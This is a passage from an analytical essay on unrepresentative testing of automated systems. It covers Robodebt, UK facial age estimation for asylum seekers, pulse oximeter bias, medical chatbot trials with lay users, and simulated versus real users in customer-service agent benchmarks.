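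Exclusion did most to hide the failure in Rotterdam, where recipients did not know how the city scored them and outsiders could not examine the model. It also hid parts of the Dutch benefits failure, especially the loop. In Australia and South Africa, leaving claimants out made the consequences easier to overlook. But officials there had enough evidence to know that their systems were rejecting or billing the wrong people, and they went ahead because they wanted the savings.

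Claimants' reports and analysts' comparisons of error rates can reveal hidden failures. But if officials are already ignoring one warning, they may ignore new findings too. Someone outside the project has to see the warning and have the power to act on it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency find problems earlier by consulting advocacy bodies and frontline staff while designing new programmes, and by carrying out "specific testing" with recipients in mind. To stop officials from hiding problems, it also recommended attaching legal advice to budget proposals, publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and legally requiring departments to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

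The proposals on testing are modest. Most rely on advocacy bodies to represent recipients, and the recommendation on specific testing does not require recipients to do the testing. None of the recommendations would let recipients or their advocates delay a launch.

In Australia, a panel of welfare recipients with the right to publish its findings could have exposed averaging in 2015, before most of the false debts existed. Outside testers are harder to silence than DHS staff, who depended on their managers, and the legal advice stayed inside government for years. But newspapers had published the criticism by 2017, and the department responded with a short pause and a much larger programme. A panel would therefore probably also have needed a release gate to stop the department from proceeding until it had answered the objection. Without one, the panel might even have helped the department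 claim that it had consulted the public.

### The limits of learning from scandals

Inquiries and court cases are unusually good at reconstructing a single failure because investigators can demand emails and question officials under oath. Few researchers see such material. But these investigations happen because something went badly wrong, so they rarely cover systems that work well or systems that fail people who never find out. Rotterdam's model became well known partly because the city was more open than others. Municipalities across the Netherlands use similar systems, and most of these are still closed to journalists.

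Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After a disaster, investigators search the files for doubts. Many successful projects probably have similar doubts on file that nobody has had a reason to look for, so a warning alone does not show that officials should have stopped. The Robodebt pilot is stronger evidence because it produced a figure for the expected errors before the scheme expanded.

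None of the four cases includes a comparison with a similar system that claimants helped to test. Amsterdam asked claimants for advice on its welfare model, but one city is not enough to show what participation usually achieves. Some of the accounts also come from parties to the dispute. Amnesty, for instance, campaigns against the use of nationality in risk scoring, and the South African error rates come from the organisations that sued.

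The difference claimants would have made is therefore a matter of judgement and depends on the fault. A few casual workers would very likely have noticed the problem with averaging, and a few grant applicants would very likely have mentioned money they held for relatives, because both faults arise from circumstances those people deal with every month. A panel of Rotterdam's welfare recipients is unlikely to have found the pattern in the scores. It is hardest to judge whether officials would have listened. The best evidence is again the Robodebt pilot, in which DHS got a clear result from its own test and expanded the scheme anyway.

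## When test data leave out the people affected: asylum seekers and patients

The Robodebt pilot ran on real benefit recipients, so its results were a good guide to what the full scheme would do to them. Teams often test AI systems on records or photographs of other people because these are easier to get. Test data are representative if the system makes mistakes in the test about as often as it will in use. This depends on who appears in the data and the conditions in which the data were collected.

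With two groups, X and Y, the overall error rate is

overall error = share of X × error in X + share of Y × error in Y.

Suppose a system is wrong about 10% of people in group X and 40% of people in group Y. If Y makes up 2% of the test data, the test will show an error rate of 10.6%. If Y makes up 60% of the people the system is used on, the real rate will be 28%. An analyst who has measured Y's 40% error rate can easily correct for the different shares. But this correction doesn't help if the members of Y in the test differ from those in real use, for example because the people in the test sat for a visa photograph and those it will be used on have just climbed out of a dinghy.

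### How software estimates an age

Many asylum seekers reach Britain without proof of age. If an immigration officer doubts someone's stated age, border staff must decide whether to treat that person as a child or an adult. Those treated as children go into the care of a local authority. A child mistaken for an adult may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and may face detention and removal, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that this first decision requires no social worker and carries no right of appeal. The young person can challenge it only through judicial review, a court case about whether the authorities acted lawfully.

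The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, wants to give officers a second opinion from facial age estimation software. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, a camera captures the face, the software converts the image into numbers, and a model uses them to estimate an age or age range. The model has learned which patterns go with which ages from photographs of people of known age. Unlike facial recognition, the software is not designed to identify anyone.

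The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. The Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (2026) puts the error margin of even the best systems at about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18.

As an example, take a girl who turns 17 today. Assume that the software's estimates form a bell curve centred on the true age. An average error of 2.5 years then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 years, and the software would put her at 18 or over 37% of the time. Operators can reduce this risk by setting a "challenge age" above 18 and treating only people who appear older than that as adults. Under the same assumptions, the results are:

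| Challenge age | 17-year-old classed as an adult | 22-year-old classed as a child |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 10% |
| 20 | 17% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 83% |

Shops commonly set the challenge age at 25. A customer of 22 who looks too young can show a driving licence, so the mistake delays her by only a minute. An asylum seeker with a disputed age usually has no document to show, so the next step is a long assessment by social workers. Mistakes in the other direction matter too, because an adult whom officers mistake for a child may end up living or studying with children. A high challenge age is therefore much harder to justify at the border than in a shop, though a low one puts more children in adult accommodation.

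### Photographs of people with papers

The Home Office tested seven algorithms and described the results in an internal report dated April 2025. It refused a freedom-of-information request for the report, saying officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue, but Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy. The tests used 2.5 million photographs, mainly from visa and residence permit applications. A smaller subset showed asylum seekers, and about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when officers usually question someone's age.

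The report focuses on the best-performing supplier, which it does not name. On average, that supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. If the bell curve in the example were centred on 18 instead of 17, the girl's chance of being classed as an adult would rise from 37% to 50%. The software also did worse on female faces. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls under 18 from the region it was 4.6 years, enough to make a 14-year-old look like an adult. In 2025, people from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group whose ages officials questioned.

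The report is much less informative about the photographs that officers will use. First-encounter photographs of 500 people make up 0.02% of the test images, so even if the software had misjudged all of them, the overall error rate would hardly have changed. The sample is also too small to compare groups reliably. If the 500 people were spread evenly over five regions, two sexes and two age bands, each group would contain 25 people, and a measured error rate of 30% in a group that size is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 48%.

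The first-encounter photographs were "routinely worse" than pictures of the same people taken months later. Some people may also have looked older for a time because of trauma or a hard journey. The Home Office's analysts could not tell how much of the poor performance came from the people's condition and how much from the pictures. This matters because better lighting at the port would fix only the problems with the pictures.

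Testing relies on documented people because analysts can score an estimate only if they know the person's true age. But the software is meant for people whose age nobody can prove, so a larger collection of visa photographs would make the results more precise but no more relevant to them. The department could instead use cases that social workers later decided, but then it would partly be measuring whether the software agrees with social workers.

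Lighthouse Reports separately analysed figures from the US agency NIST for software by Cognitec, the German company that will supply the Home Office. In one of NIST's sets of photographs, which immigration staff took of applicants using dedicated equipment and lighting, the software classed more than a third of the 16-year-olds as adults. In another, which border officers took hurriedly with webcams, it classed more than two-thirds as adults. Conditions at a British port are probably closer to those in the second set, though neither set consists of people who have just crossed the Channel.

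Across all NIST's sets of photographs, the software judged more than half of 16-year-old West Africans to be over 18, compared with less than a quarter of 16-year-old Eastern Europeans. Europeans made up under 2% of the asylum seekers whose ages officials assessed in Britain in 2025. The difference between the sexes was less consistent, with boys faring worse in the border photographs and girls in the better-quality ones.

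Raising the challenge age reduces the number of children wrongly classed as adults in every group but widens the relative gap between groups. At a challenge age of 18, a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classed as an adult, and at 24 more than ten times as likely. This is partly because overestimating a group's ages by a few years has a larger proportional effect on the share of estimates above a high threshold than above a low one. In an invented example, the estimates for one group of 16-year-olds centre on 16 and those for another on 18.5, with the same spread as before. At a challenge age of 18, the software classes 26% of the first group and 56% of the second as adults. At 24, it classes 0.5% and 4% as adults. The ratio more than triples, even though far fewer of the second group are misclassified. Judging a threshold therefore requires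 both the rates and the ratio.

Cognitec told the journalists that all the algorithms NIST tests show demographic bias, that the causes are complex and often related to image quality, and that its own software shows low bias compared with software of similar accuracy. NIST's report cards give results only for people aged 16 and 25, but most disputes concern people closer to 18.

### The government's case and the objections

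The Home Office presents the software as one more piece of information for the officer, who will still make the decision. Under the existing policy, officers treat someone who claims to be a child as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that his appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that he is "significantly over 18". If in doubt, they treat him as a child and pass the case to a local authority. Officers would not use the software on anyone they already accept as a child. The department has also dropped earlier plans for X-rays and scans, which are slower, more expensive and more intrusive.

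The best argument for the software is that officers judge age badly without it. According to POST, officials initially judged 43% of people to be adults in 6,400 age-dispute cases in the year to March 2026. Of those they judged to be adults in the second half of 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. The true share may be higher, because children who never get their cases reopened are still counted as adults. Jha cites an official inspection of 100 decisions from 2023 to 2024. Local authorities later reconsidered 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and found that 22 were children. The 29 exclude people whose cases no local authority decided, so 22 in 29 is not the error rate for all such decisions, but it shows how unreliable a confident first impression can be.

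Software with a large error could still improve on these decisions. To find out, the department would have to compare officers working alone with officers who can see the estimate, using cases where the person's true age later becomes known. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked who was taking part in testing, and whether the department would compare the software with other methods and publish the evaluation. In *Asylum*, the minister, Hanson (2025), named the Home Office's own scientific, analytical and policy teams and promised updates, but did not commit to making or publishing a comparison. Earlier that month Hanson had said the department was engaging "various stakeholders".

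The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, accepts that the software might help with first decisions. According to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, its main worry is that developers have probably never tested such systems on comparable young people. Hunger, illness, chronic stress and dangerous journeys can affect how a teenager looks. The coalition also fears automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement. An officer who would have given a boy the benefit of the doubt may not do so if the software estimates his age as 21. Requiring a human to make the final decision offers little protection if the estimate changes the officer's mind, and only a test with officers can show how often that happens.

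Social workers object that a camera cannot take a young person's background into account, as they can. Tim Cole, a medical statistician, sat on the scientific committee that advised the Home Office on age estimation. The department disbanded the committee shortly before announcing its plans for AI. Cole said the members never got the chance to set out the software's weaknesses, and he suspects the department closed the committee because they "would have been quite damning about it". He says officials considered the members' expertise too specialised to be relevant. That is a weak reason for leaving them out, because they study growth and ageing, which produce the changes in appearance that the software uses to estimate age.

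Human Rights Watch's *UK Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2026) includes an open letter in which campaigners ask the department to publish its evidence, with results broken down by age, gender and country of origin. They also ask whether the "promising" findings hold for people whose faces have aged through trauma. The results may well have been promising on average, because most of the 2.5 million photographs are of visa applicants.

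The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review the reports on its tests and trials. Independent experts can catch mistakes in the analysis and point out that the data are unsuitable, but they cannot learn from a report how the software performs on people the tests left out.

### Where the trials stand

In July 2025 the government hoped to integrate the software fully during 2026, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration Report* (2025). A round of testing due to start on 2 February 2026 was delayed because evaluating bids took longer than planned (Hanson, 2026, *Asylum*). On 28 May the Home Office awarded a three-year contract worth £322,000 to Akhter Computers and Cognitec. EIN's *Home Office awards contract, plans 2027 implementation for using AI*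 reports that the department expects to try the software on live cases at a processing centre in Dover in 2027 and to introduce it more widely in the middle of that year. The tests up to May were not used in real decisions.

A written answer of 15 July, published by UK Parliament (2026), says the department is testing the newly bought algorithm and plans further trials throughout 2026, and the launch depends on the results. The department had not yet decided how officers would see the algorithm's estimate or how much weight they should give it. In late October the campaign group Foxglove was still pressing the Home Secretary to release the impact assessments (*Email Shabana Mahmood*). In early November the plan was still to start using the algorithm at the border in 2027.

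It is too early to say that the Home Office has ignored its own findings the way the Robodebt officials did. The April 2025 report may describe a different supplier's software, and the department can still change the threshold, improve the photographs or abandon the plan. But outsiders cannot judge whether the new tests cover the right people, because the department has published neither the results nor a description of who is in the data.

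### Pulse oximeters

For decades, hospitals relied on pulse oximeters that manufacturers had tested on too few people with dark skin. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than haemoglobin without it, so the ratio of the two signals indicates the oxygen level. Melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs red light more strongly than infrared, which can distort the ratio, although the device uses the part of the signal that varies with the pulse and should in theory be unaffected by skin. Manufacturers convert the ratio into a percentage with a curve based on readings from volunteers. If most of the volunteers have light skin, the curve may give readings that are too high for people with dark skin, so a patient who is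 short of oxygen can appear well.

Guidance issued in 2013 by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy people. At least two of them, or 15% if that was more, were to have dark skin. The accuracy target applied to everyone's readings pooled together. For a typical fingertip device, the root mean square error, which averages the squared errors and then takes the square root, had to be no more than 3 percentage points. Suppose that an oximeter is off by 2 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and reads 5 points too high for two dark-skinned ones:

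pooled error = √[(8 × 2² + 2 × 5²) ÷ 10] = √8.2 ≈ 2.9 points.

The device passes, although its error for the two dark-skinned volunteers is well above the target. The test includes them, but passing does not require anyone to check their results separately.

Researchers had known about the problem since at least 1990, when Jubran and Tobin found, in *Reliability of Pulse Oximetry in Titrating Supplemental Oxygen Therapy in Ventilator-Dependent Patients*, that a reading of 92% reliably indicated adequate oxygen in White patients but often did not in Black patients. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) measured the gap on a much larger scale in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*. They compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes, and counted how often the blood's true oxygen saturation was below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. At one university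 hospital this happened in 11.7% of comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In a second dataset, from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

All these patients were ill enough for doctors to order a blood test, so the percentages do not apply to everyone who wears an oximeter. The researchers also did not measure skin colour and used recorded race as a stand-in. Still, a threefold difference is too large to dismiss, and it had practical effects during the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals used oximeter readings to decide who qualified for treatment.

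The FDA warned doctors and patients about the problem in February 2021. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance proposing that manufacturers test at least 150 people, a quarter of them with dark skin, and assess skin tone directly. This would mean about 38 dark-skinned volunteers instead of two. However, manufacturers do not have to follow draft guidance, and it does not address the oximeters that hospitals already own.

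### An X-ray model and a minority of patients

Newer medical AI can have similar gaps even after training on far more people. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues examined models that learn to read chest X-rays from images and their accompanying reports. They compared how often the models and qualified radiologists missed disease in different groups, using five collections of X-rays from different parts of the world. The models missed it more often in women and in Black patients than the radiologists did, and the gap was even larger for Black women.

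A developer who checked the results for women and for Black patients separately would have underestimated the problem for Black women. Such combined groups are usually the smallest in a data set, so their error rates are also the least certain. Collecting more X-rays from these groups would help but probably not be enough, because the models had learned to recognise patients' demographic characteristics from the images and may rely on them as a shortcut.

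### Having people's data and having people

Analysts needed only photographs to find the high error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa. But the analysts also choose what counts as an error, which comparisons to make and what to do about the results. The girls have no say in these choices, and most of them probably do not know that their photographs were used.

Young people who have been through an age assessment could tell the department what the pictures leave out. One might explain that officers photographed him at four in the morning after a night in wet clothes. Another might say that he doesn't know his date of birth, or that he claimed to be an adult to avoid being separated from a friend, which the Home Office's guide acknowledges children sometimes do. They could also test the explanation that officers will give. The department has promised full information to people who undergo the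 process, but a frightened 16-year-old speaking through an interpreter may not realise that the estimate can be wrong or that he is allowed to disagree with it.

A patient's symptoms can suggest a problem that an oximeter misses, such as when she feels breathless while the screen shows 95%. Her complaint is a reason to take a blood sample, though it does not replace one.

### Consent from people who can hardly refuse

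The Home Office could make its test more representative by photographing more people as they arrive, but asylum seekers depend on the department for shelter, safety and the decisions on their claims. Someone asked to take part in a trial may reasonably fear that refusing will look like an attempt to hide his age. A child who has arrived alone has no parent to advise him, and the department asking for his consent also doubts that he is a child.

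*The Belmont Report* (1979), an American statement of principles for research on people, describes this problem in prisons. Respect for prisoners seems to require letting them volunteer, yet prison conditions may subtly pressure them into research they would not otherwise volunteer for. Banning all testing with people in the state's power would protect them from this pressure, but a system built for them would then get its first real test when it was already deciding their cases.

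Reusing old photographs raises a separate problem of consent. EFF, a digital-rights group, questions what lawful basis the Home Office or its suppliers could have had for seeking consent to train on asylum-seeking children's pictures. According to the July answer, Cognitec trained the core model on its own collection, not on the department's data. But the department did use asylum seekers' pictures for testing, and people who handed over a photograph to claim asylum did not thereby volunteer to help evaluate software.

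How much harm a test can do depends on who sees the result. In a silent test, the software estimates a person's age but the officer deciding the case never sees the estimate, so an error cannot put a child in adult accommodation. The test still uses people who could not freely refuse, and someone has to protect their images. The planned trial on live cases in Dover would add to the risk of a wrong decision if officers see the estimates. It would be sensible to complete a silent test on first-encounter photographs, and publish the results by region, sex and age, before any officer sees an estimate.

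Adults who came to Britain as children and now have documents and a secure right to stay could choose much more freely whether to take part. They could let the department use their arrival photographs, which analysts could check against a proven age, and they could advise on the process without risking their own claims. But this group would exclude people who failed to prove their age and people the government removed from the country, and the software's worst mistakes may be among them.

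## Experiments with members of the public, and with simulated users

Tests of a medical chatbot can give misleading results even when the cases are suitable, because developers usually give the chatbot a complete written description of the patient, including every symptom a doctor would ask about. In real use, patients describe their own symptoms, may not know which ones matter, and then have to decide what to do with the answer. Experiments with members of the public can measure how much difference this makes.

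*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run with 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024. LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots.

### A trial of chatbots as medical advisers

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what was important.

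Participants imagined having the symptoms, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

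When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have.

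Most participants in every group chose the wrong level of care, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions. A developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the failure.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers also checked how often a relevant condition came up during each conversation, which shows where things went wrong.

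| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate at which a relevant condition was identified fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

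To find out why, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the chatbot needed, and only seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

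Small omissions could have serious consequences. Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that participant to seek emergency care. It suggested to the other that the cause might be a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room, according to the transcript in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). People who don't know that a sudden onset matters have no particular reason to mention it.

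The chatbots also made mistakes. In two transcripts, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the chatbot gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The second loss occurred when participants chose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than they would have by picking at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But another held back some information and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions, and a third corrected a chatbot that had misread the symptoms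 of a kidney stone.

Thirty transcripts are enough to show that these problems exist but not to measure how common they are. If 16 of 30 opening messages are incomplete, the true share could be from about 36% to 70%.

### What cheaper tests would have predicted

Developers often measure a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark for humans. People using the same model almost always scored lower on the scenarios. Developers could correct for a constant gap, but exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did on each scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right.

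An exam question already describes the case, so it doesn't test how well people describe it themselves, which is where many participants went wrong. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this omission the "preformulation gap".

A simulated patient also has to hold a conversation, but using one did not reproduce the human results. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it the same scenarios, and ran 300 conversations between it and the three chatbots. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, much better than the human participants. It was also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, it chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas people with the same scenario and chatbot often disagreed.

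The simulation also gave little indication of which scenarios people would find hard. If simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people using GPT-4o scored only about 3 points higher when choosing the level of care. The researchers had only ten scenarios to compare, so the true figure could be between 1 and 6 points. They found no relationship for naming conditions. They tested only one prompt and one model as the patient, and a better simulation might predict people's scores more accurately.

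### Newer models and people with real symptoms

All three chatbots date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. The models in the trial were good at naming conditions when they had all the facts, and most of the failures arose in the exchange with the user. The trial therefore does not quite support the quotation in the University of Oxford's announcement of the results, that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". More medical knowledge would not necessarily fix these failures, but a chatbot that asked better questions might.

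A study at Google provides good evidence for this. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, invited Fitbit users in the United States to describe their own symptoms to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the chatbot. In the first, the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four used follow-up questions to get more information, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

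An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a healthcare provider. By this measure, the chatbot also did better than doctors who wrote their own lists from the same transcripts, though the doctors could not ask their own questions.

These results are much more encouraging than those of Bean and colleagues, but they concern only the first loss of information. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and did not test whether people chose the right condition from it or went to the right place for help. The accuracy figures also cover only the 1,228 participants, about 9%, who reported a diagnosis, and someone who cannot afford a doctor has none to report. Those who reported a diagnosis differed only slightly from the rest in age, gender and weight, but none of these measures income or insurance. Accuracy was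 similar in a separate panel drawn from the general population, again based on reported diagnoses.

Trials with clinicians have also had more positive results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, and reviews which found that clinicians did better on average with AI than without it. The size of the benefit varied widely, and the reviews warned of biased studies and selective publication. Clinicians know which symptoms to mention and can recognise an implausible answer, so they probably avoid many of the problems that the British participants had.

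*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases that gave them all the facts. The best model chose correctly between emergency care, other medical care and self-care 74% of the time, and the researchers saw no overall improvement from older to newer models.

It is harder to tell whether people now make better decisions with chatbots, because few researchers observe those decisions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* examined 96 articles on chatbots as a source of health information for the public. In most, researchers rated the chatbot's answers or asked people about their views and habits. A trial listed by Syfrah comes closer to testing whether people decide better. It randomly assigns laypeople to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or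 a search engine, and compares their decisions with their first guesses, DeepSeek's own decisions and doctors' decisions.

### Who took part in the British trial

The participants in the British trial were well enough to complete an online study, and a wrong choice would not harm them. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledged that this removed the stress of a real emergency. This could bias the results in either direction. A frightened patient may forget to mention something, but she knows her own body and can answer questions that the scenario did not cover.

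The researchers recruited a sample that mirrored the British population, which suits a trial measuring the average effect. But participants had to speak English and use an online research platform, which excluded some of the people who would struggle most with a chatbot. Others who would struggle took part, but in numbers too small to study separately.

A group that makes up 2% of adults would supply about 12 of the 600 responses for each chatbot, or roughly one per scenario. If people in this group chose the right care 34% of the time and everyone else did so 44% of the time, the researchers would need about 190 responses from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A sample that mirrors the population would need about 9,500 responses per chatbot to include that many.

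Recruiting the group directly would be far more efficient. Participants in the British trial received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total. A trial with people who speak little English would cost more per person, since it would need interpreters and probably help from local charities to find participants, but it could be much smaller than a representative trial designed to answer the same question.

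### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Most detailed comparisons between simulated and real users come from customer service and use a benchmark called τ-bench. An AI agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight, and can look up and edit records in a database. Normally a language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the agent made the right changes and gave the customer the required information.

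For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. They recruited White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in three age groups, as well as young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the nine groups had about 40 members, and each person did four tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o.

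To judge how well the simulation predicted these results, the researchers sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers. They then compared that success rate with the rate for real people at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of tasks at that level × gap between the two success rates).

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With simulated customers, the agent succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. With people, it succeeds on 60% and 40%. Both averages are 50%, but the simulation is off by 20 points at each difficulty level, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. The formula uses absolute differences, so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out.

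| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SAE speakers, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE speakers, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| SAE speakers, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE speakers, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Because the researchers picked three tasks from each of six evenly spaced levels, the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. That figure almost exactly matched its success rate with SAE speakers but was about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the dialect groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

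Some of the calibration error is probably due to chance. The hardest tasks were those the agent failed in all five attempts with simulated customers, and it would probably have succeeded on some of them with more attempts. Even a perfect simulation would therefore seem to underestimate success on these tasks. But this applies equally to both dialect groups, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

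The cause of the gap is less clear. The groups differed in race as well as dialect, and participants self-reported both. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as changing an order to the wrong item, in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' tasks and 25.2% of SAE speakers' tasks. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 members, so its result is especially uncertain.

Simulated customers were also about twice as likely as real ones to use polite phrases and to ask questions. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the real failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's technical mistakes and too little on misunderstandings. An unclear agent might have caused many of these misunderstandings, even if the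 customer technically made the error.

### A larger comparison with 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested whether other models would simulate customers better. They recruited 451 people to work through 165 retail and airline tasks, with three people attempting each task, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

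The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the best. The researchers call this "easy mode" because the simulated customers cooperated too readily and provided too much information at the start. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more when the agent made a mistake, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach.

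The researchers scored simulators out of 100 for how closely they resembled people, combining measures of behaviour, task success and feedback. The best simulator scored 76.0. Different batches of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so that is a fairer target than 100. More capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer.

On task success alone, however, some simulators came close to matching people. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different batches of people. This supports using simulators to estimate overall success rates, at least for a population like these participants, who were mostly English-speaking Americans. The results for AAVE speakers suggest that simulators might be less accurate for a particular minority.

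Both studies depend on the automatic check at the end of each conversation, which often disagreed with the participants. Participants said that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The check can reject a good solution, but a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. For a benefits chatbot, the more worrying case would be a claimant who leaves satisfied with incorrect advice, and neither an automatic check nor her own rating would be enough to rule that out.

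Telling a simulator to behave more like a person may not work. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, some of the simulator's habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling their simulator to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups it had represented worst.

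### Imitating poor English or a vulnerable person

Researchers can change how a request is written and see whether the answer gets worse, without simulating a whole conversation. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests people typed to chatbots in Chinese and used a language model to translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 models and had another model grade the answers.

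Less fluent requests generally received worse answers. The researchers rated each request on a four-point scale for several aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary and spelling. One step up on one of these scales improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, so three steps would improve it by 0.12 to 0.42 points. Someone who writes English badly is likely to score low on several scales at once. For comparison, making the model ten times larger improved the answer by about 0.21 points.

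The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to mirror poor organisation and a limited vocabulary. This is a particular problem for someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter because she cannot write a good one herself.

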